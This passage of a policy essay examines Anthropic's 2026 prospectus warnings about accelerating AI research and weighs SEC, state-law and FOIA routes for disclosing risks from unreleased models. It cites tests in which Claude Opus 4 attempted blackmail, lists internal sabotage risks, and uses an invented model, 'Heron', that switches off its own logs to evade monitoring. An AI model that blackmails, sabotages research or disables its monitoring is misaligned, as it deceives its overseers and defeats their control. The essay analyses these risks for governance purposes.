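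Few people noticed the change at first. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) says that most attention went to the new financial results in the same amendment. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) is typical of that focus. IT之家 also found a new statement by Anthropic that it did not plan to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. Anthropic was considering changing its safety policy to keep people in control of development.

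METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report three days later. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI progress was accelerating "by less than a factor of 2". METR had access to the unredacted version and, according to Zinner, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. That is consistent with the public statement, but readers of the statement would hardly guess that the company was within 2% of its threshold. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. AP (2026) reported more simply that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

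On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than the ones it already had. The day before, it had said in the system card for the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent because the system card covers a single model and the investor disclosure covers the company's research as a whole, but someone who read only the system card would have been much less concerned.

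Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public could learn that an important safety threshold had been crossed only by comparing drafts of a securities filing. Anthropic also gave no definite response in the filing, writing that it was still "evaluating the implications", though its policy already contained plans for this stage, such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for threats from staff and models.

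### What was new to someone who had read the risk reports

The table compares the prospectus with what Anthropic had already published elsewhere.

| Subject | Prospectus | Earlier publications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of coding | "A large and growing share" | More than 80% of the code added to its production codebase (June 2026) |
| Claude's share of research | Models "increasingly perform our research" | Claude led about 26% of the work by August (September 2026) |
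| Sabotage by an internal model | It could undermine research, create vulnerabilities or affect later models | A longer list of ways it could happen, with a rating of the overall risk (April 2026) |
| Blackmail | Models could do it | Tests in which Claude Opus 4 tried it (May 2025) |
| Faster AI research | The threshold was met (November 10) | Progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2" (August 2026) |

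The June figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which The Decoder summarised. On most subjects, then, Anthropic gave investors a vaguer version of what it had already told the public. A year earlier, Partnership on AI had found the same pattern at other companies, which left model test results out of their formal reports.

Two disclosures by Anthropic are exceptions. The company admitted that it had failed in the past to notice that progress was accelerating, and it announced that it had met the research threshold. Both disclosures matter to officials as well as investors. A company that has already missed faster progress is less reliable at monitoring a threshold that depends on noticing it.

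The prospectus was less useful on unreleased models. The passages that journalists quoted give no facts about any particular unreleased model, such as Model 2, and the November decision refers only to "future models". Zinner points out that the filing does not say which models these are, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but couldn't share them because Anthropic had redacted them. Investors therefore had to accept a conclusion about these models without seeing the forecasts behind it.

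### What other developers have filed

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. Its prospectus devoted 38 of more than 250 pages (at most 15%) to risk factors, while Anthropic's devoted 93 of 335 (28%), according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The gap in pages about AI is probably wider, because SpaceX also had to cover rockets and satellites.

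Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were among the 50 companies in the close reading of 10-Ks, none of which disclosed anything about dangerous capabilities in their reports for 2024. Their AI divisions are small parts of very large businesses, so they can more easily treat such a capability as immaterial. They also haven't had to market themselves to new shareholders as AI companies. Anthropic's only business is AI, so a serious failure of one of its models would threaten most of the value of its investors' shares.

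OpenAI has confidentially submitted a draft prospectus but had not published one by late October. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected the company to go public in 2027. OpenAI will be the best comparison with Anthropic, since the two companies build similar models and face similar risks. If OpenAI's prospectus contains much less about its internal models than Anthropic's, it will be hard to explain the gap by differences between their businesses.

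The studies of 10-K and 8-K filings leave out developers listed only outside the United States, such as Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong. A rise in AI warnings among American companies is therefore no evidence that Chinese developers have told their investors more about AI risks.

### Candid, evasive or written for the wrong people

Much of the press remarked on how alarming the prospectus was. Nolan called it "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company going public, and Mills made the same judgment. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) put the length in its headline. Nolan added that the warnings were not very surprising because Anthropic has long spoken openly about these dangers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

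Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in its prospectus. He wrote that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and wanted to sound as much like a normal company as it could. In his view, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company argues in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals without it.

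Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. The press compared Anthropic with other companies going public, most of which have nothing nearly as dangerous to disclose. It is fairer to compare the prospectus with what Anthropic and its chief executive say elsewhere, and it is milder and less exact than those statements. "Could pose existential risks" is much weaker than a 10% to 25% chance, even if that figure covers AI from every developer. Still, a company is unlikely to be candid about probabilities in a prospectus, because it can be sued over any number it gets wrong.

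IT之家 notes that a prospectus promotes a company as well as disclosing its risks, so sceptics may take talk of self-improving models as advertising. This is plausible for the threshold, since a company that says it expects its research to speed up is also telling investors to expect better products. But it is a poor explanation for Anthropic's admission that it had failed to notice earlier accelerations, which is unlikely to attract customers or shareholders.

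Another critic, Chakravorti, objects that the prospectus counts harm to the public only as a cost to shareholders, and proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement". Several passages support the objection. In one, quoted by Ortutay, the company warns that models could develop too quickly for adequate safeguards, which "could increase the likelihood of safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and so damage the business. The company also says that a catastrophe could be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover. Shareholders would then face an uninsured loss and, arguably more important, the people harmed might never be compensated.

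The criticism has particular force at Anthropic because the company is a public benefit corporation, as the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of everyone its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Securities law gives only the shareholders a disclosure document backed by heavy liability.

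A Public Risk Statement would partly duplicate Anthropic's risk reports. The most useful addition would be a duty to update the public as quickly as the company updates investors. In November, Anthropic revised its prospectus twice in just over a week as its view of the threshold changed, while the latest entry on its policy page was still the August report.

### After the shares were sold

The offering went ahead despite the warnings. On November 18, eight days after telling investors it had met the threshold, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, a total of about $81 billion. Some buyers may have accepted the danger, some may have seen faster research as a reason to buy, and many probably never read that paragraph.

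Trading was due to begin the next day, and Anthropic's unreleased models were soon in the news for the cryptographic findings of November 30 and December 5. The company announced both to investors and the public at the same time, so its investors were not at a disadvantage, but it largely chose the timing.

A company selling shares needs its prospectus to be accurate when buyers commit their money, so investors quickly learned that Anthropic had changed its mind. After the sale, Anthropic no longer had this reason to disclose such changes quickly. Its first regular report as a listed company will be its 10-K for 2026, due by the end of March 2027, because the prospectus already included third-quarter results. If Anthropic had decided on November 25 instead of November 10 that it met the threshold, no item on the 8-K would clearly have required it to say so, and investors could have waited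 four months to read about it in an SEC filing.

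## Adding AI-specific rules to securities disclosure

The SEC could add an item to Form 8-K for AI models that cross a safety threshold, as it did for cyberattacks in 2023. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI item based on the cyberattack rule, and other groups have suggested further changes. Most of these proposals would give investors more information about how AI affects a company's business, but few would reveal much about an unreleased model.

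### What the proposals would require

Strauss and colleagues would begin with SEC staff guidance on how the existing rules apply to AI, including plain examples of material AI incidents, such as systematic model failures, major outages and significant changes to safety guardrails. Guidance isn't binding law, but it can strongly influence what companies file.

Companies would use a new 8-K item to report any AI incident that meaningfully affected their business, such as a model mispricing loans. A new section of the annual 10-K would describe how each company tests and monitors its AI systems, who is accountable for them and which suppliers they depend on. Companies would label the main facts with machine-readable tags so that analysts could compare them.

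The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee made a more modest recommendation in December 2025. The committee wants companies to define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", say whether the board oversees its use, and report AI's material effects on internal operations separately from its effects on consumer products. It adopted the recommendation 14 to 2, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). One figure behind the recommendation is that 60% of S&P 500 companies see AI as a material risk but only 15% disclose anything about board oversight of it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The committee would fit the new disclosures into existing rules and give companies up to a year to prepare.

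Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from July, is voluntary. It is the broadest of the three because it covers the development of AI as well as its use, and harm to people as well as to profits. Its questions for companies include which thresholds trigger the board's attention or a public disclosure.

### Which proposals would reach an unreleased model

The table applies the proposals to Heron, the invented unreleased model, assuming that a listed company owns it.

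| Proposal | Heron's hacking score jumps | Heron switches off its logs | Heron takes over most internal AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-K item for AI incidents | No | Only if it affects the business, for instance by delaying a launch | No |
| Standing 10-K section | Probably not | Only a general account of monitoring | Yes, in outline |
| Disclosure of board oversight | No | No | No, only who is responsible |
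| Separate reporting of material effects | No | Only if the effect is material | Yes, if the effect on operations is material |
| Voluntary recommendations | If the company considers the danger material | Perhaps, in its incident figures | Yes |

The first column is nearly empty because Strauss and colleagues chose business impact as the trigger and rejected "abstract" capabilities. Investors, courts and boards already understand effects on operations and earnings. That trigger is sensible for a chatbot that gives customers wrong answers. But an unreleased model has no customers, so the company can learn that the model is dangerous long before it affects the business.

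The committee's distinction between internal operations and consumer products is useful because a developer whose models do a large part of its research would have trouble arguing that this has no material effect on its operations. The developer would have to describe that effect, but not what the models can do or how often they misbehave.

The SEC could cover Heron with a different trigger, by requiring an 8-K within four business days of a company deciding that it has met a threshold in its own published safety policy. The notice would name the threshold, the date and the planned response. The SEC wouldn't have to judge the model, because the company would already have done so. If Anthropic had been a listed company under this rule, it would have had to file a notice in November 2026, when it decided that it had met its threshold for AI research automation. But a company could avoid the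 duty by making its thresholds vaguer or dropping them, so the rule would work best if another law required companies to have thresholds.

### How the cybersecurity rule has worked

Jia, in *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, recommends that the SEC introduce AI disclosure rules gradually, as it did for cybersecurity. SEC staff issued cybersecurity guidance in 2011, the Commission issued its own in 2018, and the final rule followed in 2023. Jia thinks the slow start helped companies absorb the rule easily. But an AI rule that took the same twelve years, starting now, would not arrive until 2038.

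Item 106 requires companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk, and Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires them to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding it material.

To delay a notice for national security or public safety, the company must promptly explain the incident to the FBI or another suitable agency, and the Justice Department must decide before the four days run out. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a joint letter from five banking and securities trade groups, complains that the company and the government must act while still working out what happened. An AI rule would need a similar delay, since a notice that Heron could defeat a common security system might help attackers before anyone had fixed the system. Deciding whether to grant a delay could be even harder, because officials would have to understand an unfamiliar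 model in a few days.

The best evidence in favour of the rule comes from a doctoral thesis, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (Bell, 2026). It found that the rule made disclosure of incidents faster and more informative, even though other laws already required companies to disclose many of them. Companies' first notices became shorter and less specific, but more of them discussed materiality and led to follow-up notices. Share prices also reacted more strongly to 8-Ks than to other announcements of breaches, even after Bell adjusted for the incidents' severity.

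Most companies don't use the new item, though. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) sorted filings by what they described instead of by item number. It found 309 about cybersecurity incidents, only 48 of them under Item 1.05. Even after the rule took effect, companies reported about two thirds of incidents under other items, mainly Item 8.01, which is voluntary. By May 2026, 29 companies had used Item 1.05 and 50 had used Item 8.01, according to a law firm's count reported by ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

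SIFMA argues from figures like these that Item 1.05 is unnecessary, but SEC staff's May 2024 advice to use Item 1.05 only for material incidents better explains much of the shift. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) links that advice to the move to Item 8.01, and also finds that later notices give more detail about the affected systems and data. Companies may also prefer Item 8.01 because it doesn't commit them to calling an incident material.

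SIFMA's complaint about extortion is more persuasive. Criminals have threatened to report their victims to the SEC unless they pay a ransom. A thief who had copied Heron's weights could make the same threat.

The annual descriptions have been less useful than the incident notices. Haapamäki and Sihvonen (2026), in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, analysed 3,440 descriptions from the first year and found that their quality varied. Investors barely responded, according to Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent*. Earlier studies reviewed by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that SEC guidance on cybersecurity made companies write more, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality of disclosure improved.

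So if the SEC adopted only one of these ideas for AI, an incident item would probably do more good than a new 10-K section. It may still work less well for internal models than it has for cyberattacks. When hackers steal a customer database, the customers may notice, and other laws often require the company to tell them, so a company that stays silent may be caught. But when Heron switches off its own logs, outsiders are unlikely to find out.

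### Harm that shareholders don't pay for

New disclosure items tied to business impact would still count only shareholders' losses, which is the main weakness of the materiality test. If a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, the expected loss to society is $100 billion. If the developer is worth $500 billion, its shareholders' expected loss is at most $0.5 billion, or 0.5% of society's. They would lose no more in the $100 trillion disaster than in a $1 trillion disaster that bankrupted the company.

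One reply is that many investors own shares in thousands of companies. A pension fund might have $5 billion in the developer and $500 billion elsewhere. If the disaster had a 0.1% chance of happening, and would wipe out the developer and halve the value of everything else, the fund's expected loss would be $5 million on the developer and $250 million on the rest. The fund would have a strong interest in knowing about the risk, but a court would probably ignore the $250 million because it isn't a loss on the developer's own shares.

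A better reply is to change the test for materiality. Partnership on AI distinguishes financial materiality, which concerns investors and lenders, from impact materiality, which concerns effects on people, society and the environment. Europe's sustainability reporting standards use both. They have no separate topic for AI, but a company that finds AI material must add one if the existing topics don't cover it adequately. Under this approach, a developer could not leave out Heron's hacking ability just because an attack would mainly hurt people other than its investors. The developer would still decide for itself whether the danger was material. American securities law also has no general test for impact materiality.

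Disclosure to investors is most useful for less extreme incidents, which can still lose a developer a contract or a product launch. Disclosing them could also reveal weaknesses that might later contribute to a catastrophe. However, Partnership on AI rates incident reports as of limited use to investors and of primary use to regulators, insurers and safety researchers.

### Developers that stay private

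The new reports would apply only to developers that have to file with the SEC, and it has become easier for large companies to stay private. Before 2012, a company generally had to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders of record. The JOBS Act raised this to 2,000, or 500 who are not "accredited", meaning that they don't meet certain thresholds of income or wealth. Employees paid in shares don't count, and a pooled investment vehicle counts as one shareholder even if 300 people invest through it. Moini points out in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* that a company worth $500 billion with 200 institutional shareholders could stay below the limits.

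Strauss and colleagues would count the individual investors in pooled vehicles and narrow the exemption for employees. They would also require a company to register once it passes a limit on private fundraising, such as $1 billion over its lifetime or 250 shareholders. Moini would instead add registration triggers based on a company's size, such as its valuation or revenue. Under either plan, a company could file reports without listing its shares on an exchange.

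The limit on fundraising would suit frontier AI particularly well, because developers spend a great deal on training a frontier model long before it earns anything. California's most important duties don't apply to a developer with no revenue, but a billion-dollar limit on private fundraising would probably apply to one years before its first sale.

This gap is smaller than it was when Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025. Anthropic has since listed its shares, and xAI now belongs to a listed company. OpenAI is still private, and a new laboratory could be too. But registration would only bring these companies under the existing rules, which barely address unreleased models. Moini accepts this and calls securities law "the wrong tool" for regulating AI safety.

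### Why more rules can produce more boilerplate

Companies facing lawsuits often prefer statements that nobody can prove wrong. SIFMA reports that companies' annual cybersecurity sections now give similar accounts of committees, reporting lines and response plans. The trade groups want the rule repealed, so they have an interest in describing it as useless, but the researchers' finding that markets did not react supports that description.

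Incident notices carry a different risk, because a company has to describe an event before fully understanding it and can then be sued for its mistakes. SIFMA wants the SEC to confirm that the legal protection for forward-looking statements covers predictions about an incident's scope, effects and repair.

That protection could reasonably go a little further for AI incidents. The SEC could ask for a short first notice and protect honest mistakes in it if the company corrected them promptly. Deliberate lies would get no protection. Bell found that companies now follow short notices with fuller ones, which suggests that staged reporting is workable.

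The form could also include questions that are difficult to answer with boilerplate, such as "On what date did you discover the incident, had you released the model, and has the same thing happened before?" A company would have to give a date and two yes-or-no answers, whereas it could respond to "Describe your approach to AI oversight" with a page of general prose.

### Whether the SEC has the expertise and authority

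The SEC does not appear well qualified to judge frontier models. It created an AI Task Force in August 2025, but according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026), the task force's job is to bring AI tools into the agency's own work.

The SEC could check companies' AI disclosures without testing the models itself. It doesn't test companies' firewalls, but it can still ask whether a company told investors what it knew about a breach. For AI, it could consult the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on technical points, though someone at the SEC would still have to know enough to recognize when to ask. A filing that mentions "irregular logging in a development environment" may refer to a routine software fault or to a model that evaded its monitor.

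Legal authority is a harder problem, as the SEC's climate rule shows. In March 2024, the agency required companies to report on climate risks and greenhouse gas emissions. It suspended the rule a month later because of lawsuits, stopped defending it in March 2025 and proposed to repeal it in May 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026). One of the agency's reasons for the repeal is that the rule goes beyond the traditional scope of securities law, according to Computershare's *Recent SEC proposals on reporting, climate disclosure, document e-delivery*.

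A rule about catastrophic AI risks to the public would face the same objection. The SEC could avoid it by tying the rule closely to investor losses, as Strauss and colleagues do, but that rule would miss most of what makes Heron dangerous. Congress could resolve this by giving the SEC explicit authority, which would also protect the rule if the agency changed its mind.

### Where the SEC is heading

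The current SEC has shown little interest in AI-specific rules. When the Investor Advisory Committee presented its recommendation, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins replied that existing rules already require companies to report on AI if it is material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). He urged his colleagues to "resist the temptation" to write detailed requirements for every new thing that affects a business. He is largely right that existing rules cover AI's effects on sales, costs and lawsuits. But a dangerous model with no foreseeable effect on earnings can fall outside those rules, even if the SEC applies them carefully.

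In 2026 the agency moved towards less disclosure in general:

- In January, Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, opened a review of the main disclosure rules, aiming to stop them from compelling immaterial information.
- In May, the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, as Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* explains.
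- That month it also made the proposal on risk factors that Georgiev opposed, which includes a five-year "on-ramp" for newly listed companies, according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Transformative Reforms to Help Public Companies Conduct Registered Offerings* (2026).
- In September, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposed leaving it to state law and companies' own documents to decide when shareholders can put proposals to a vote. Shareholders could lose a federal route for demanding a report on AI risks.
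- In November, it proposed cutting back disclosure of executive pay, in what WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) calls the biggest overhaul of those rules since 2006.

Reporting twice a year would weaken early warning the most. A large company that learns of a new risk on January 1 has about 130 days to update its risk factors, because the report is due 40 days after the quarter ends. With half-yearly reports and the same filing time, it would have about 220 days. Strauss and colleagues argue that if quarterly reports end, stronger rules on prompt notice should replace them. That would be a fair exchange, but the SEC has not proposed it.

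The SEC may repeal or simplify even the cybersecurity rule that supporters of an AI rule would be copying. The five trade groups have asked the SEC to repeal both parts of it, and Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying the annual section, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

President Trump supports one AI-specific requirement, a change of terminology that would give investors no new information about any model. On November 28, he wrote that the SEC's Paul Atkins would soon make the term "Super Intelligence" mandatory in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the SEC could do this.

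A future SEC could reverse course, and its staff could issue guidance quickly. For now, Congress and the states are more likely than the SEC to create a new duty to report on internal models.

### Compelled speech

A company could also challenge a new disclosure rule under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. Courts have traditionally given the government more room when it regulates securities. They also allow it to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, a standard from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*. Companies have had some success arguing that particular disclosures don't meet that standard.

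The most important securities case is *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. In 2010, Congress told the SEC to make companies report whether their products contained minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some companies had to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The federal appeals court in Washington struck down that requirement in 2014 and confirmed its decision in 2015. The majority thought the statement forced a company to "confess blood on its hands". The court left in place the duty to investigate the minerals and file a report.

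States and companies made a similar argument against the climate rule, saying it forced businesses to take part in a political debate. The SEC stopped defending the rule before the court decided the question, so the case gives little guidance on AI.

In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful content, because it made them give opinions on a contested subject. A company could challenge a compulsory safety case on the same ground, since a safety case also calls for an opinion. The state would have a good answer, because the blocked law concerned other people's speech on a website, whereas a safety case concerns the company's own product.

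These decisions suggest that a duty to publish facts, such as "Heron switched off its logs on October 12" or the share of sabotage attempts that a monitor missed, would be fairly easy to defend in court. A duty to label Heron "a catastrophic risk to the public" would be much more like the conflict minerals statement. The proposed notice that a company has met its own threshold falls between the two, but is closer to a fact, because the company wrote the threshold and decided for itself that it had been met.

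xAI is testing how far this reasoning protects a rule about AI. In December 2025, it sued to block a California law that makes developers publish a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. The law covers systems offered to the public, so it wouldn't apply to Heron, but the outcome could affect later rules that do. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI's complaint doesn't rest on free speech alone. The company also argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, an objection that developers could raise against almost any detailed public report on an unreleased model.

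## Protecting secrets and keeping the separate disclosures consistent

California and New York already partly address the trade secret objection by letting developers redact parts of the documents they publish. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows redactions necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. New York's RAISE Act allows redactions for the same reasons. Neither law lets a developer redact a monitor's catch rate just because the number looks bad.

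### What a developer can redact and what it must keep

In both states, a developer that redacts a passage must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years. But these duties apply only when a developer redacts something. If its staff never write the sensitive passage, readers get no notice that anything is missing.

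Martinez, in a commentary on SB 53, points out that developers' right to redact covers only published documents, not the confidential summaries of internal risk they send to the state. She worries about developers that use other companies' proprietary information under non-disclosure agreements. That problem is probably small for these quarterly summaries, since a developer can usually summarise a risk without including a supplier's secrets.

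SB 53 also has no rule on how long a developer must keep the test results and logs behind a quarterly summary. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years, according to Kodama and Chen. A developer would be wise to keep everything that long, because investors can bring a Rule 10b-5 claim up to five years after a misleading statement.

### Whether the public can request the reports

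California exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and reports from safety staff from its Public Records Act. The legislature said that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Inside the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may see the reports on internal use.

New York meant to do the same, but its law seems to contain a drafting mistake. The New York State Senate's text exempts reports on internal use made under section 1421, but section 1422 is the one that requires them, so a journalist could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them. A court might well read the reference as a mistake, since the same law requires the state to receive these reports confidentially. The legislature could remove the doubt by correcting the section number.

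State exemptions don't bind federal agencies. If California passes an incident report to a federal agency, or a developer briefs one directly, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies. It lets anyone obtain an agency's records unless one of nine exemptions covers them. Exemption 4, the most relevant for AI companies, protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

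The Supreme Court made Exemption 4 much easier to use in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked for the amount of food stamps that each shop in the country redeemed. Courts had long asked whether releasing the information would cause "substantial competitive harm", but the Supreme Court rejected that test because the words aren't in the statute. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the decision, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, partly dissenting, wanted companies to show genuine harm to their business as well.

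The Court did not decide whether an assurance of confidentiality is necessary. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider it anyway, and says it can be implied, for example by an agency's long habit of protecting similar records. *Multiple Post-Argus Decisions Hold No “Assurance of Confidentiality” Required* (Wolff, McCarthy and Sterling, 2021) reported that several courts had since not required one. A developer should still get the assurance in writing before it hands over Heron's test results.

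Information also has to be commercial, which is less certain for a model nobody can buy. In the Ninth Circuit's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), journalists wanted reports on the make-up of federal contractors' workforces. The government argued that headcounts were commercial because they affect how much a contractor can sell. The court disagreed and held that commercial information is either made for sale or describes an exchange of goods or services for profit.

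If Heron's developer plans to sell the model, its safety results are probably commercial. The court gave a product's health and safety record as an example of commercial information, and also accepted forecasts of future business. But if the company will only use Heron internally, a report on how many copies are running and what share of the research they do looks a lot like a headcount. Training methods could still qualify as trade secrets, and a separate exemption covers classified material. Congress could settle the matter by exempting these reports by statute, as California did.

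Companies can also lose protection through inattention. The Labor Department gave contractors a chance to object before releasing their reports. It withheld 16,755 reports from the 4,141 contractors that objected, and released the reports of those that didn't.

### Confidential treatment at the SEC

Securities filings are public, but companies can ask the SEC to keep parts of them confidential. According to the SEC staff guide *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019), most requests concern contracts attached to a filing. The company files the contract with the omissions marked, sends the SEC a complete copy, names the FOIA exemption it relies on and explains why investors don't need the omitted parts. Since 2019, most companies have used a simpler procedure that lets them redact immaterial, private details without applying first.

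Neither procedure lets a company omit material information. Suppose Heron's developer has to file a large computing contract. It could probably black out the hourly price of chip time if that price isn't material, but it could not black out a material clause that lets the supplier cut off service after a safety incident.

Confidential treatment is therefore little help with a fact that is both material and dangerous to publish, so the company has to describe the risk without revealing the method. Answers to SEC staff are easier to protect. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Requesting Confidential Treatment In Connection With SEC Comment Letters And Issuer Responses* explains that a different rule, Rule 83, covers information a company didn't have to file. If SEC staff asked whether any internal model had evaded oversight, Heron's developer could request confidentiality for the technical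 part of its reply.

### Whom a company can tell first

Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure", bars listed companies from giving market insiders important news before everyone else. It applies when a company, or someone acting for it, reveals material nonpublic information to certain people. The law firm Sheppard Mullin lists these people as brokers and dealers, investment advisers and managers, investment companies, and shareholders who could foreseeably trade on the news.

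Regulators aren't on the list, so a developer can normally send California a report on Heron without publishing it. Customers, suppliers and business partners aren't on it either, because the SEC wanted to leave out ordinary business communications, according to *FAQs Regulation FD*. A developer that finds a flaw in widely used encryption can therefore warn the companies that need to fix it. It should take more care with a partner that also owns its shares. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power.

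Suppose Heron's developer privately tells its five largest shareholders that the October incident, in which Heron switched off its logs, will delay the model's launch by three months. Regulation FD applies because the delay is material and the shareholders could easily sell. If the company discloses the delay to them intentionally, it must publish the news at the same time, as the SEC explained when it adopted the rule. If an executive lets the news slip, the company must publish it promptly. The regulation's text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines "promptly" as within 24 hours of a senior official learning of the slip or by the start of the next day's trading in New York, whichever is later. If the official learns of it at 6 p.m. on an ordinary Friday, the company has until the market opens on Monday.

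The company can avoid publication if the funds expressly agree beforehand to keep the information confidential. Private meetings are also lawful if nobody reveals anything material. SEC staff answers reproduced in PwC's *Section 101. Rule 100* confirm that directors may speak privately with shareholders. A director could explain how the board oversees internal models, but could not reveal that one of those models had just caused a delay.

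Regulation FD covers only companies that report to the SEC. Until OpenAI registers, it can brief its investors privately, as long as it doesn't mislead them.

### Trading on what a model can do

A leak that breaches an employee's duty to the company falls outside Regulation FD, but it may break insider trading law, according to PwC's text. That law forbids employees to trade their company's shares on material information that isn't public. It also covers outsiders who misuse information they received in confidence, such as a third-party assessor testing Heron or an official reading a report about it. Passing a tip to someone else can be illegal too.

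People with inside knowledge of unreleased models may be more tempted to trade in other assets. During the cryptography scare of December 2026, someone who bet $100,000 against bitcoin on the Tuesday would have made about $29,000 by Saturday morning. There is no public evidence that anyone with inside knowledge did this.

The law on such trades is less settled. In 2024, a San Francisco jury found a drug company executive liable for using news about his own employer to trade a similar company's securities. The same reasoning could apply to an engineer who knew that Heron could defeat a common security product and bet against its maker. US regulators generally treat bitcoin as a commodity, and commodities law has its own ban on fraud.

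A developer can reduce the danger by requiring everyone on its Heron access list to get permission before trading. State regulators need a similar rule. California and New York both run large pension funds that may own shares in AI companies, and New York's office may pass safety reports to other government bodies. The office should make sure that nobody who manages pension investments receives those reports.

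### When two documents disagree

Pao and colleagues, lawyers at Cooley, describe a "dual misrepresentation risk" in which a company's safety report and its SEC filing can each be used as evidence against the other. Investors can use the safety report to argue that the company knew its filing was misleading, as they did with the regulatory record in the Cruise case. A state can use the filing to argue that the safety report was misleading. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, so a misleading sentence in a 10-K could break state law directly.

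The same risk tends to look graver in a company's 10-K than in its report to the safety regulator. Lawyers fill the 10-K with warnings because warnings protect the company from investor lawsuits. But the company has reason to reassure the regulator, because an alarming report may bring an inspection or a new rule.

Pao and colleagues identify scope as one of two common causes of conflict between disclosures. A safety report may describe monitoring for a single family of models, while the chief executive tells investors that the monitoring covers "all" models. They advise companies to look for words such as "every", "global" and "fully".

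The other cause is terminology. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. Heron's developer could therefore truthfully tell California that it hasn't deployed Heron, but an investor who read the same sentence probably wouldn't guess that the model handles 62% of the company's internal inference tokens. SB 53 itself defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. A theft of weights counts for a developer's reports only if it leads to death or injury, but under the law's employee protections it also counts if it leads to property damage.

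Secrecy limits the risk at first because investors usually can't see a confidential state report when they sue. The 1995 law that protects companies' forecasts also generally stops them from demanding documents until a judge lets the case proceed. But a court can later order the company to hand over its copy, even if the report is exempt from public records requests. Officials can compare the report with the company's other disclosures much sooner.

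### One incident in three documents

Suppose Heron switched off its logs on October 12, engineers found out on October 14, and the company decided this was a critical safety incident under SB 53. The table gives two invented versions of what the company might write.

| Document | Inconsistent version | Consistent version |
|---|---|---|
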